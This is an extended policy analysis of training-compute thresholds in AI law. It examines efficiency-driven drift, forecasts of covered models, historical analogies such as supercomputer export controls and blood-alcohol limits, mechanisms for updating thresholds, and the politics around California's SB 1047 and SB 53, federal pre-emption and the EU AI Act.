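A threshold set at the wrong value is technically easy to fix, because developers already measure the quantity and officials only have to change the exponent. Replacing the metric takes more work. Someone has to develop the new measure and show that it is good enough, companies have to set up ways to report it, and those who benefited from the old one may object. In California, Bommasani and colleagues recommended that policymakers prepare for both, with ways to revise or replace metrics as well as update values. Most updating clauses in AI rules are better suited to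 changing a number than to replacing a metric.

### How far a fixed threshold drifts

Researchers keep finding model designs and training methods that reach a given level of performance with less computation. If the compute required falls by a factor of *r* each year, then a capability that took 10^25 operations at the start will, after *t* years, take:

10^25 ÷ r^t

If efficiency improves threefold each year, the same capability needs about 1.1 × 10^24 operations after two years, or about 2.8 × 10^23 if it improves sixfold. A developer could then match the capability of the models legislators had in mind while staying far below the threshold.

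*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) gives the best-known estimate of *r* for language models. It used more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance at predicting text halved about every 8 months (95 per cent interval 5 to 14 months). That is an improvement of about 2.8-fold a year (range 1.8 to 5.3).

The figure for image recognition is similar. Winter and Bullock report that the cost of training a basic image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy fell from $1,000 to $5 between 2017 and 2021. Part of this 200-fold drop came from cheaper hardware. If the compute a dollar buys doubled every two years, hardware accounts for a factor of four and better methods account for the remaining factor of 50, which is a factor of about 2.7 per year.

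A sixfold rate is slightly above the top of Ho and colleagues' range, but it is plausible. Their later paper on general benchmarks, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), found faster improvement than earlier studies had. The table shows how much the choice of rate matters.

| Yearly improvement | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 5.6 × 10^24 | 3.1 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
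| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 |

After three years, the improvements implied by the slowest and fastest rates differ by a factor of 37. A legislature that wanted to lower its threshold automatically each year would not know by how much. Heim and Koessler noted in 2024 that only a few papers had measured these improvements and that researchers did not agree on which kind of performance to use. A method that reduces the compute needed for text prediction may have a larger or smaller effect on a model's ability to plan a cyberattack.

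Models trained with a given amount of compute may also become more capable without the risk rising as quickly. Heim and Koessler treat the rate of efficiency improvement as an upper limit on how quickly a threshold may have to fall. Defenders may use the same models to find and repair software flaws, or societies may learn to cope better with attacks. A capability that was alarming in 2023 could then be tolerable in 2026, and the threshold could stay the same or even rise.

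### Cheaper computing and the number of covered models

Better methods are a reason to lower the threshold, but cheaper computing pushes officials to raise it. A model trained with 10^25 operations doesn't become more dangerous when computing gets cheaper, but more companies can afford to train one. Regulators then have more models to examine, and smaller firms become subject to the duties. Heim and Koessler point out that if a government raises the threshold for this reason alone, it saves money by accepting more risk.

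In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (April 2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning estimated the growth in covered models. They projected how much compute the industry would have, assumed what share would go to training, and divided that share among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023. These are their median forecasts of the total number of models released by each date, with 90 per cent intervals.

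| By the end of | Above 10^25 operations | Above 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32 to 64) | 7 (3 to 11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) |
| 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) |

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used a different method and reached a similar median for the higher threshold, about 30 models by the start of 2027, with low and high scenarios of about 10 and 80. Its median for the start of 2030 was 235 models, with low and high scenarios of 61 and 528.

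The latest detailed count fits Kumar and Manning's forecast but includes no models newer than mid-2025. Epoch AI lists 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates used at least 10^25 operations, and another 22 that it could not rule out. Kumar and Manning's medians imply about 34 by mid-2025, halfway between 23 at the end of 2024 and 45 at the end of 2025. Only rougher evidence exists for 2026. In April, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI Act* (2026) that tens of models were expected to pass the EU threshold in the coming months.

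These numbers don't translate directly into legal duties. Kumar and Manning included models that developers may never offer in Europe, and they left out companies that modify someone else's model enough to acquire duties of their own. Many models in a cumulative total will also be out of use by 2028. Even so, 165 models would be about four for every person now in the AI Office's safety unit.

Training compute is also hard for outsiders to measure. Only nine of the 33 estimates on Epoch AI's list carry its "high-precision" label. Many developers publish too little for a direct calculation, so Epoch AI inferred the training compute of several models from their benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Outsiders who do this are estimating compute from capability, although the law uses compute because capability is hard to measure. A regulator can avoid the problem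 by requiring records from the developer or its cloud provider.

### Missing dangerous models and catching harmless ones

Winter and Bullock conclude that a compute threshold is likely to become both underinclusive and overinclusive soon after legislators adopt it. The drift calculation explains the underinclusiveness, but the overinclusiveness needs more explanation. If methods improve, new models trained with 10^25 operations will be more capable each year, so it is hard to see why the threshold would start to cover harmless models.

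Because developers differ in skill, a fixed compute threshold can cover harmless models and miss dangerous ones at the same time. Suppose that a typical developer would have needed 10^27 operations to build a model with a dangerous capability in 2023, and that better methods cut this number to a third each year. By 2027 a typical developer needs about 1.2 × 10^25. A developer three times as efficient needs only 4.1 × 10^24 and can build the dangerous model without crossing a threshold of 10^25. A developer a third as efficient as the typical one needs 3.7 × 10^25, so a model it trains with 2 × 10^25 is covered but lacks the dangerous capability. In this example, the threshold covers too many models at first, makes both errors in 2027, and by 2029 is so high that all three developers could build the dangerous model without crossing it.

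Experience with AI models can also give legislators a reason to change a threshold. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations, which put it above the EU's threshold. Legislators included such models because they might be dangerous, and Heim and Koessler expect precautionary thresholds to rise as people learn which models are not. A threshold can therefore turn out to be too cautious even if the models have not changed.

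Officials can't decide whether to raise or lower a threshold until they decide what it is for. The EU's AI Act targets models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Heim and Koessler read this as a group that changes over time, so the threshold should rise with the frontier. A model trained with 10^25 operations was among the largest in 2023 but isn't in 2026, so the threshold is now too low for this purpose. Someone who wants to stop models from giving a particular level of help with biological weapons would say that the same threshold is too high.

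Changes in how companies build models also make it harder to decide what a compute threshold should count. Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pre-training, partly because later training added little compute and partly because the established scaling laws describe pre-training. Both reasons weaken if a developer spends heavily on reinforcement learning. A model that uses 6 × 10^24 operations for pre-training and the same amount for reinforcement learning falls below the EU's threshold if only pre-training counts, but exceeds it if the full 1.2 × 10^25 counts. Counting all training prevents developers from avoiding the threshold by moving work into an exempt stage, but the relationship between total compute and capability is less well understood.

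Neither count includes inference compute, so a developer can still get better answers from a model below the threshold by using more compute when it runs. Inference compute also makes training compute harder for outsiders to estimate. Epoch AI could not infer the training compute of OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 from their scores, because the scores also reflected the extra compute the models used to answer.

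Kumar and Manning assumed that 40 per cent of AI compute would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028. They warn that such estimates vary widely, and cite an Epoch AI model in which training's share is 90 per cent in 2024 and 70 per cent in 2028. The share falls in both sets of figures. If that is right, legislators who set thresholds on training compute are counting a shrinking part of the computation behind what AI systems can do.

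### American controls on supercomputers

The United States has tried to regulate computing power with a numerical threshold before. In the early 1990s, it restricted exports of supercomputers to keep the machines from countries that might use them to design missiles or nuclear weapons. Officials defined a supercomputer by its speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The threshold in 1991 was 195 MTOPS, according to Winter and Bullock.

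Commercial computers soon passed the threshold, including machines that foreign companies made outside American control. The Clinton administration raised it to 1,500 MTOPS in 1994, 7,000 in 1996, 12,300 in 1999, and then 20,000 and 28,000 in 2000. The outgoing administration announced the sixth increase, to 85,000, on January 10, 2001, as Wagner reported at the time in *Clinton Revises Computer Export Control Regulations*, though Winter and Bullock date it to 2000. The threshold had risen 436-fold in about ten years, doubling roughly every fourteen months.

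The government made these increases with care. According to the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal programmes for Congress, the rules from 1996 also varied by destination. Exports to Western Europe and Japan needed no licence, a second group of countries could buy machines of up to 10,000 MTOPS without one, and about 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel, faced tighter controls. Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart at Stanford had studied which military programmes used which machines. According to GAO's summary, they found that controls below 7,000 MTOPS would become steadily less effective, harm the credibility of export controls and burden the computer industry unreasonably.

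In the late 1990s, engineers learned to link many ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers. A country barred from buying a machine above the threshold could instead buy a hundred below it and connect them. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the system ineffective because officials were controlling individual machines and could not stop buyers from linking them. Changing the threshold could not have solved that problem unless it was set low enough to cover ordinary office computers.

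The government nevertheless kept adjusting the number. In January 2002, President Bush raised it to 190,000 MTOPS for the more tightly controlled countries, according to the White House's *Statement by the Deputy Press Secretary* (2002). That August, GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that officials needed a more thorough analysis to justify the change, and that their report had focused on how widely available such computers were. Availability can show that a control no longer works, but not what an adversary could do with the machines.

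Officials replaced MTOPS only in 2006, with a measure called Weighted TeraFLOPS. Winter and Bullock count almost seven years in which the old metric had no significant relation to the purpose of the controls. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) criticised the administration because its explanation of the replacement did not cover everything Congress had required it to consider.

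This case shows the risk of locking in a metric more than the risk of locking in a number. Officials changed the number many times, but each change also let them put off deciding whether to keep measuring individual machines. An AI regulator that regularly raises its threshold, from 10^25 to 10^26 and then to 10^27, could likewise put off deciding whether to keep its metric.

The comparison has limits. Training compute is a total, so a developer cannot avoid a threshold by spreading one training run over many small machines. A closer equivalent of clustering would be a method that produces a dangerous system without a large training run, such as distilling a larger model, chaining several models together or using far more computation on each answer. The consequences of error also differ. A company that needed an export licence could lose a sale to a foreign competitor, whereas a developer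 above California's threshold has to file reports.

### Home taping and driverless cars

In the computer case, officials at least kept revising the rule. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 failed because Congress based a definition on its prediction that digital audio tape would become the normal way to record music. Record companies and equipment makers had argued for years over whether people could legally copy music at home. Congress allowed the copying but required makers of digital recorders to pay royalties, and it set detailed rules for the devices.

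The Act's definition of a digital musical recording excluded music stored on a computer hard drive. When the record industry sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player, a federal appeals court held that the Act did not cover the device, because it copied files only from a computer. The judges recognised that their decision would "effectively eviscerate the Act", but they followed its plain wording. Digital tape never caught on, and the Act was obsolete before the end of the decade.

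Nevada quickly corrected a legal definition that was too broad. In 2011 it passed the first American law on driverless cars. The law defined an autonomous vehicle as one that used artificial intelligence, sensors and satellite positioning to drive itself without a human's active intervention. Commentators soon noticed that this definition technically covered new cars with automatic collision avoidance, since their computers briefly take control. Legislators had not meant to impose heavy rules on ordinary cars, so they repealed the law and passed a more detailed definition.

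The difference depends largely on who noticed the error and how it affected them. Nevada's definition threatened most new car models, and the mistake was obvious to anyone who read it. The recording statute left out a product that did not yet exist, and the companies that benefited from the gap had no reason to ask Congress to close it. If a compute threshold catches too many models, developers will complain, and some may come to oppose the whole law. Developers of dangerous models below the threshold will probably not complain, so officials have to look for the dangerous models it misses.

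### Were these cases chosen because they failed?

Winter and Bullock call their case studies representative of how rules become misspecified. The cases may well show how this happens, but they cannot be used to estimate how often, because Winter and Bullock selected rules that had gone wrong. They acknowledge that they made no detailed comparison with rules outside emerging technology. Estimating the failure rate would require a list of early technical thresholds chosen without regard to how they turned out, which their paper does not include.

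A law that is badly written at first can still be repaired, though the repair can take a long time. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons in orbit, and the Soviets then developed missiles that left orbit before completing a full circle. The two governments closed that gap in 1979, but twelve years is a long time to leave a gap concerning nuclear missiles. American courts also narrowed a computer crime statute that, read literally, made it a crime to break a website's rules.

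Blood-alcohol limits were an early threshold that worked out better. In 1939 Indiana passed a law that treated a blood-alcohol level of 0.15 per cent as evidence of intoxication, when researchers had little data on crashes. In the 1960s Robert Borkenstein and his colleagues compared thousands of drivers in crashes in Grand Rapids, Michigan, with other drivers on the same roads, and found that crash risk was already rising at levels well below 0.15. States lowered their limits to 0.10 and later to 0.08. All of them had adopted 0.08 by 2004, under pressure from a federal law that threatened their highway money. Utah went to 0.05 at the end of 2018.

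The first blood alcohol limit, 0.15, was much too lenient, but it gave police a reason to measure drivers and researchers something to test. States also set different limits, which allowed comparisons. Moving from 0.15 to a national standard of 0.08 still took 65 years. Blood alcohol remained a sound proxy throughout because alcohol affects a driver today much as it did in 1939. Compute is a less stable proxy, so legislators can't be as slow to revise a threshold based on it.

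In radiation protection, experts changed the metric as well as the limit. In 1934 the body now called the International Commission on Radiological Protection recommended a limit for workers of 0.2 roentgen a day, very roughly 500 millisieverts over a working year in modern units. It reduced this to an average of 50 millisieverts a year in the 1950s and to 20 a year, averaged over five years, in 1990. Meanwhile it moved from the roentgen, which measures ionisation in air, to doses that account for the type of radiation and the sensitivity of different organs. Long studies of people exposed to radiation, including survivors of the atomic bombs, provided evidence for the later reductions.

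The Commission could do this because it was a permanent expert body that expected to revise its own work. But its recommendations did not bind governments, and American regulators kept the 50-millisievert limit when they revised their rules in 1991. Like Winter and Bullock's examples, these two are not a fair sample. They do disprove the claim that an early number must become permanent, and in both cases officials used later research on actual harm to decide whether to raise or lower the number.

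### Ways to keep a threshold current

The simplest remedy for a bad proxy is to regulate without one. Winter and Bullock cite American antitrust law as an example, which bans agreements in restraint of trade and leaves judges to work out the details. A similar AI law might require every developer to take reasonable care. But a company planning a training run would lose the advance notice that makes a compute threshold attractive, so the other remedies keep the proxy and try to limit its errors.

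**Delegated updating** lets an agency change the rule without a new statute. Under Article 51(3) of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, the European Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It could therefore raise the compute threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 floating-point operations. It can also add benchmarks and other indicators, though removing compute from the Act altogether would probably need legislation. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, can object to a delegated act.

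The clause lists algorithmic improvements and hardware efficiency as reasons for a change but does not specify the direction of the change. Heim and Koessler think the reference to hardware may rest on a misunderstanding, because cheaper hardware changes who can afford a model but not how dangerous the model is. They also think the clause should have listed better knowledge of which models are risky and changes in society's ability to cope with them.

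Agencies can revise a rule quickly when they want to. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and Nvidia responded with modified chips, the A800 and H800, that complied with the rule. A year later, the department announced controls on those chips as well and waived the usual 30-day wait, so they took effect within a week. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said that if companies redesigned a chip to get around the limits, "I'm going to control it the very next day." The department had treated the chips as a matter of national security, and Nvidia's new products made the gap in its rule obvious. An official deciding whether the 10^25 threshold is still right has no such clear evidence.

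**Scheduled review** requires someone to reexamine a threshold. Senate Bill 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions that contain the compute and revenue thresholds, but only the legislature can change them. The EU has delegated the power to make such changes but has set no timetable for review. Winter and Bullock caution that agencies often treat required reviews as a formality, though many experts still recommend well-designed ones. Heim and Koessler propose that regulators review compute thresholds at least every couple of months. Few legislatures could keep up with that, which is an argument for letting an agency make small changes between statutes.

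**Moving thresholds** change without anyone deciding to change them. Kumar and Manning describe one that covers every new model within a factor of ten of the largest existing training run, with the regulator updating the reference point every three months. Their median forecast is that it would capture 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with 90 per cent intervals running from 6 to 35. A factor of about three would capture 6 to 8 models, and a factor of about 32 would capture 20 to 24.

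Raising the threshold in step with the largest training run would help an agency plan its staffing, but it would worsen the problem of missed capabilities. Suppose the largest run and the threshold both grow fourfold a year, while efficiency improves threefold. A model at the threshold would then match one trained a year earlier with twelve times that year's threshold compute. Models with capabilities that were alarming when the rule began would soon be exempt, even if nobody had found a defence against them. The regulator would also need to know the size of the largest run, which its developer may not want to disclose. As with Hooker's yearly ranking, a company's duties would depend on its rivals' models.

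A threshold could instead use *effective compute*, which adjusts the number of training operations for improvements in methods. A model trained with 10^24 operations would count as 3 × 10^24 if its methods were three times as efficient as those of a reference year. In principle, this corrects the drift. Heim and Koessler advised against using it in regulation because researchers had not settled on a measure of performance, developers could calculate the adjustment only after training, and outsiders would need access to trade secrets to check it. The 37-fold spread in the drift table is another reason for caution.

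**Purpose clauses** state a threshold's purpose in the statute and tell courts to interpret the threshold accordingly. Winter and Bullock recommend them for compute thresholds that are likely to end up in court, but note that there is little empirical evidence on how well such clauses work. A purpose clause could help a judge decide whether reinforcement learning counts toward the threshold, or whether a company that splits a project between two subsidiaries has trained one model or two. It could hardly help with a model that everyone agrees used 9 × 10^24 operations. The judges in the Rio case followed the statute's text even though they understood what their decision would do to the statute, and a number leaves less room for interpretation than a definition.

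**Expiry dates** put the burden on those who want to keep the rule. If a threshold lapses after three years unless legislators renew it, an outdated number cannot stay in force through inaction. But legislators may also fail to renew a good rule because they are busy or divided, and companies that dislike it can wait for it to lapse. A narrower version would let the number expire but keep the reporting duty. The agency would have to set a new threshold by a fixed date, and if it missed the date, a fallback chosen in advance would apply. This would protect the reporting system from political deadlock, though legislators would still have to choose a sensible fallback.

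The remedies that rely on officials' judgement are all biased if only developers above the threshold submit reports. Officials can learn from these reports that some covered models are harmless, but not that the threshold has missed dangerous ones. They will therefore tend to use an updating clause to raise the threshold.

### Whether governments have changed their AI thresholds

No government appears to have changed the number in a training-compute threshold. Biden's order required the Secretary of Commerce to define the covered models and update the definition regularly, but Trump revoked the order before the department had finished its first rule. The Diffusion Framework lasted four months. California, New York and Illinois still use a threshold of 10^26 operations.

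In March 2026, New York amended the RAISE Act to replace its compute-based test for a large developer with one based on revenue. Legislators made the change before the act had taken effect, and the result matched California's law. The amendment is therefore evidence that legislators can change a rule early, but not that they learned anything from applying it.

The EU is the better test because its threshold has been in use the longest and the Commission has explicit power to change it. In February 2026, the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the compute threshold, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi reported that by April, experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI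 Enters Into Force* (2026) calls the July package the first substantive amendment to the Act and mentions no change to the threshold.

It is too early to call this lock-in. The duties have applied only since August 2025, and changing the threshold every few months would make it hard for companies to plan. Still, the threshold dates from 2023. If efficiency triples each year, a capability that took 10^25 operations then would take about 3.7 × 10^23 three years later. The number of models above the threshold has probably grown from 4 to several dozen. California's Department of Technology must deliver its first recommendations by January 1, 2027.

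## Political cost and backlash

Some critics of early regulation think that a crude first rule uses up the political support lawmakers would need to revise it. They argue that legislatures have little time for any one subject, and that opponents can easily attack a rule whose own supporters cannot say why the number is 10^26 and not 3 × 10^25. If opponents defeat the rule or get it repealed, the next bill is harder to pass, because legislators have learned that the subject is politically risky and companies have learned how to fight.

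Each part of this argument needs its own evidence. To show that a threshold bill crowded out something better, critics would have to point to useful bills that died because of it, since a busy calendar isn't enough. To show that crudeness draws the attacks, they would have to find opponents who attack crude thresholds but leave better-targeted rules alone. To show lasting damage, they would have to compare what the same legislature could pass before and after a defeat. Nevada is evidence against lasting damage, since it repealed its definition of driverless cars and then passed a better one, but the example is limited because almost nobody wanted to keep the old definition.

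### From Senate Bill 1047 to Senate Bill 53

The closest comparison is California's Senate Bill 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. According to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, the bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 operations. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reports that it also covered modified versions on which another company had spent at least $10 million.

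The $100 million cost test made the effective threshold higher than 10^26 operations. Heim and Koessler estimated that a run of 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, so a model would have reached $100 million only at about 1.4 × 10^26. Computing was getting cheaper fast enough that the effective threshold would have risen to about 2.8 × 10^26 after two years, although the number in the statute stayed the same.

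SB 1047 would have required much more than reporting. Before training a model, developers would have needed a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely. AGORA, a database of AI legislation, also lists annual audits, incident reports within 72 hours and a new regulatory board in its entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. Developers would also have had to submit their safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm or imminent threats to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

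The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, so the crude threshold did not stop most legislators from supporting it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he described the key question as whether a threshold should depend on cost and computation or on a system's actual risks. He wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill applied stringent standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, without considering whether people used it in high-risk settings or with sensitive data.

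Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not "afford to wait for a major catastrophe", and he was open to a California-only law if it was based on evidence about where AI was heading.

Newsom's point about small models is an odd reason for a veto, because it supports covering more models, and the veto left models of every size without the bill's safeguards. The commentator Zvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, replied that the real choice was whether to require safe development of the most capable future models or to let companies develop them unsafely and add restrictions later. Newsom's complaint about basic functions is stronger, at least against heavy duties. It is weaker against a light duty such as reporting, since filing a report on a large model is a small burden even if most customers use the model to summarise email.

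Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener drew on their report when he expanded his next bill, Senate Bill 53. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in training cost | Over 10^26 operations |
| Extra test for the heaviest duties | None | Developer's revenue over $500 million |
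| Safety plan | Written before training | Published framework |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Companies that sell computing power | Had duties of their own | No duties |
| New regulator | Board of Frontier Models | None |
| Who could change the compute threshold | A state agency, from 2027 | The legislature |

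Wiener also kept protections for employees who report dangers and a plan for a public computing cluster. If Newsom's main objection had been to model size, he should have objected to Senate Bill 53 too, because it uses the same 10^26 threshold and still ignores how people use a model. The biggest change was in how much the bill required of developers. Company opposition had also softened. Anthropic, which had only hesitantly supported the final version of Senate Bill 1047, endorsed Senate Bill 53 before the legislature's final vote.

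The veto delayed the basic duties by about a year, since a statute signed in 2024 would normally have taken effect in January 2025. The delay to audits will be longer, because Senate Bill 1047 would have required them from 2026 and Illinois will require them from 2028. California moved back towards audits in September 2026, when Newsom signed two laws that set up state frameworks for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering auditors (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

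The defeat of Senate Bill 1047 improved the law in one respect. Senate Bill 53 attaches light duties to a crude proxy, as Heim and Koessler recommend, and New York and Illinois were willing to follow it. But the new law is harder to update, because only the legislature can change the threshold. It also defines incidents more narrowly. Senate Bill 1047 would have counted a model acting on its own in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, which describes the events of summer 2026 better than most of the categories in Senate Bill 53.

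California's experience is better evidence that defeating a threshold weakens the next rule than that it prevents one. Within a year of the defeat of Senate Bill 1047, the same senator and the same governor put the same number into law. The fight over the bill also left the legislature time for other AI legislation. Newsom noted in his veto message that he had signed more than a dozen other bills on specific AI risks in the previous 30 days.

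### Federal attempts to block state laws

Opponents in Washington have tried to block state AI laws through pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on most state rules aimed at AI, whatever their trigger. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

President Trump then tried to achieve something similar without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the steps. An executive order of December 11, 2025 told the attorney general to create a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws, and it cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade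 Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, asked for comment on a statement that federal law already overrides a state law like Colorado's where the two conflict.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act had no compute threshold. It regulated AI by its use, as some critics of such thresholds recommend, and covered systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both challenged it in court. Before any court ruled, the state replaced the act with a version based on notifying people, which Governor Jared Polis signed on May 14, 2026. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the replacement dropped many important safety and testing requirements. Colorado's use-based law suffered a worse defeat than California's law based on training compute.

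The industry has complained mainly about the number of different state rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law because it risked "a fragmented regulatory environment", according to Broadband Breakfast, but he signed it. The group estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of that is extra tax revenue from an assumed rise in AI use, so the estimate depends on that assumption. The group's president, Matt Schruers, told a panel in December that the goal was a harmonised national approach and that conflicting rules burden small businesses most, as Keith reports.

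The leading pre-emption bill shows that people who want to override the states can accept a compute threshold. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan circulated in June 2026, which would have pre-empted state laws for three years. The FRONTIER Act, which they introduced the next month, covers only developers of models above 10^26 operations. But the White House called a light disclosure bill in Utah with the same threshold "unfixable". The bill's sponsor, the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia, objected to the three-year period because, as he told the December panel, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." He plans to reintroduce his bill.

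In October 2026 Anthropic also circulated a draft federal bill that would pre-empt Senate Bill 53, the California law it had endorsed, according to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Under the draft, outside evaluators would assess the most advanced models, and the Commerce Department could ask a court to block a model only if it posed an imminent and foreseeable danger of harm on the scale that Senate Bill 53 defines as catastrophic. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and Anthropic said it would revise the pre-emption wording and reconsider the risk thresholds.

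These disputes are mostly about whether states should regulate AI, and how strictly. Hooker, Cohere and Newsom did object to compute thresholds themselves, but the campaign for pre-emption would have gone ahead even if every state law had used a better measure. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that on November 22 the country's governors proposed leaving risks of national scope to Washington and letting states govern how AI is used in areas they already oversee. That division would seem to give catastrophic risk, the subject of Senate Bill 53, to Congress.

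### Europe's postponed deadlines

The EU's experience with its high-risk rules supports the critics more directly. These rules cover uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing, and legislators scheduled most of them to apply from August 2, 2026. Companies were supposed to rely on harmonised standards, which are technical documents that explain how to meet a legal requirement. Standards bodies did not finish them in time, and many governments were late in choosing the authorities to enforce the rules.

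Mondaq's *The AI Digital Omnibus* recounts that the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules on November 19, 2025. The resulting law, the AI Omnibus, entered into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the original deadline. It moved the rules for uses like recruitment to December 2, 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices and toys to August 2, 2028. Companies that had gambled on a delay avoided the early spending of those that had prepared on time, and more may gamble the next time the EU sets a deadline before the standards exist.

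The Commission first proposed starting the rules once standards and other support were available, or on a final date at the latest. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns companies not to expect another extension, but if the standards are late again, legislators will face the same choice in 2027.

Opening the law also let legislators change its substance. They loosened a duty to train staff and took AI in machinery out of the direct scope of the high-risk rules, according to Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026). They also added the ban on non-consensual intimate images and gave the AI Office stronger powers. The changes did not satisfy critics of the Act such as Raposo (2026), whose *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* called them "more cosmetic than real" and said that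 Brussels had only given itself more time while leaving too much regulation in place.

The Omnibus appears to have left the 10^25 threshold alone, and National Law Review notes that the duties attached to it kept their original timetable. Those duties had faced a smaller version of the same problem when the Code of Practice, due in May 2025, came out in July, only weeks before they began. The threshold itself needed no technical standard, because developers could count operations without one.

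In both Europe and Colorado, legislators retreated on rules about how AI is used, while compute thresholds survived. The most likely reason is that rules on uses such as hiring and lending affect banks, employers and hospitals as well as AI developers, whereas only a handful of developers have trained models using more than 10^26 operations. If forecasts of more than 200 such models by 2030 are right, compute thresholds will have more opponents by then, unless legislators raise the thresholds.

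### The best case against regulating early

There is little evidence so far that compute thresholds provoke a special backlash. Critics of early regulation have a better argument that doesn't depend on one.

Most opponents of AI rules can argue against a rule without denying the danger if the rule has a real flaw, and a crude threshold has one. Newsom could accept that catastrophe was possible and still veto the bill, because its defenders could not deny that a small model might be dangerous. A government that waited for a validated measure would have a test it could defend in its first major political fight. Until then, it could work on policies that face less opposition, such as funding testing institutes and protecting whistleblowers, which would also improve the later rule.

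Critics can also argue that fights over regulation create permanent opponents. In August 2025, backers including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to the industry. It later campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. The group will still have money to spend when researchers have a better measure, and a legislature that has already lost a fight or had to postpone its own deadlines will have less credibility against it.

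This argument is persuasive for heavy duties. Senate Bill 1047 would have required audits, shutdown controls and a new regulator based on a compute threshold that Newsom could easily criticise, and the EU set dates for detailed product rules before anyone had written the details. The argument is less persuasive for reporting duties, which passed in three states with the same threshold. It also depends on opponents having no valid criticisms of a better measure. Today's capability tests have large errors, and a company's lobbyists could attack a disputed time-horizon estimate as easily as a count of operations.

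A vague rule can be easier to attack than a crude one. In September 2026, Senator John Kennedy asked the Senate to pass a bill that would require a "kill switch" in advanced AI systems. Senator Rand Paul objected that the mandate was so open-ended it could reach search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch "into drug prescription analysis" (News, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). A compute threshold helps answer that objection, because ordinary prescription software falls far below 10^26 operations.

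### The political cost of waiting

A government that waits for validated measures may have to regulate in a hurry after a disaster. The US Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act in July 2002, weeks after the telecoms company WorldCom admitted to a huge accounting fraud. The legal scholar Roberta Romano later argued that several of its rules on company boards and auditors had little support in existing research. But a law passed in haste can still be good. In 1937 the medicine Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 Americans, and the next year Congress required drug makers to show that a new product was safe before selling it. Legislators had been working on a drug bill since 1933, so the text was largely ready when the disaster gave them the votes to pass it.

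Supporters of early rules can also argue that public concern may fade before validated measures are ready, and that a government would then lack the majority it needs to use them.

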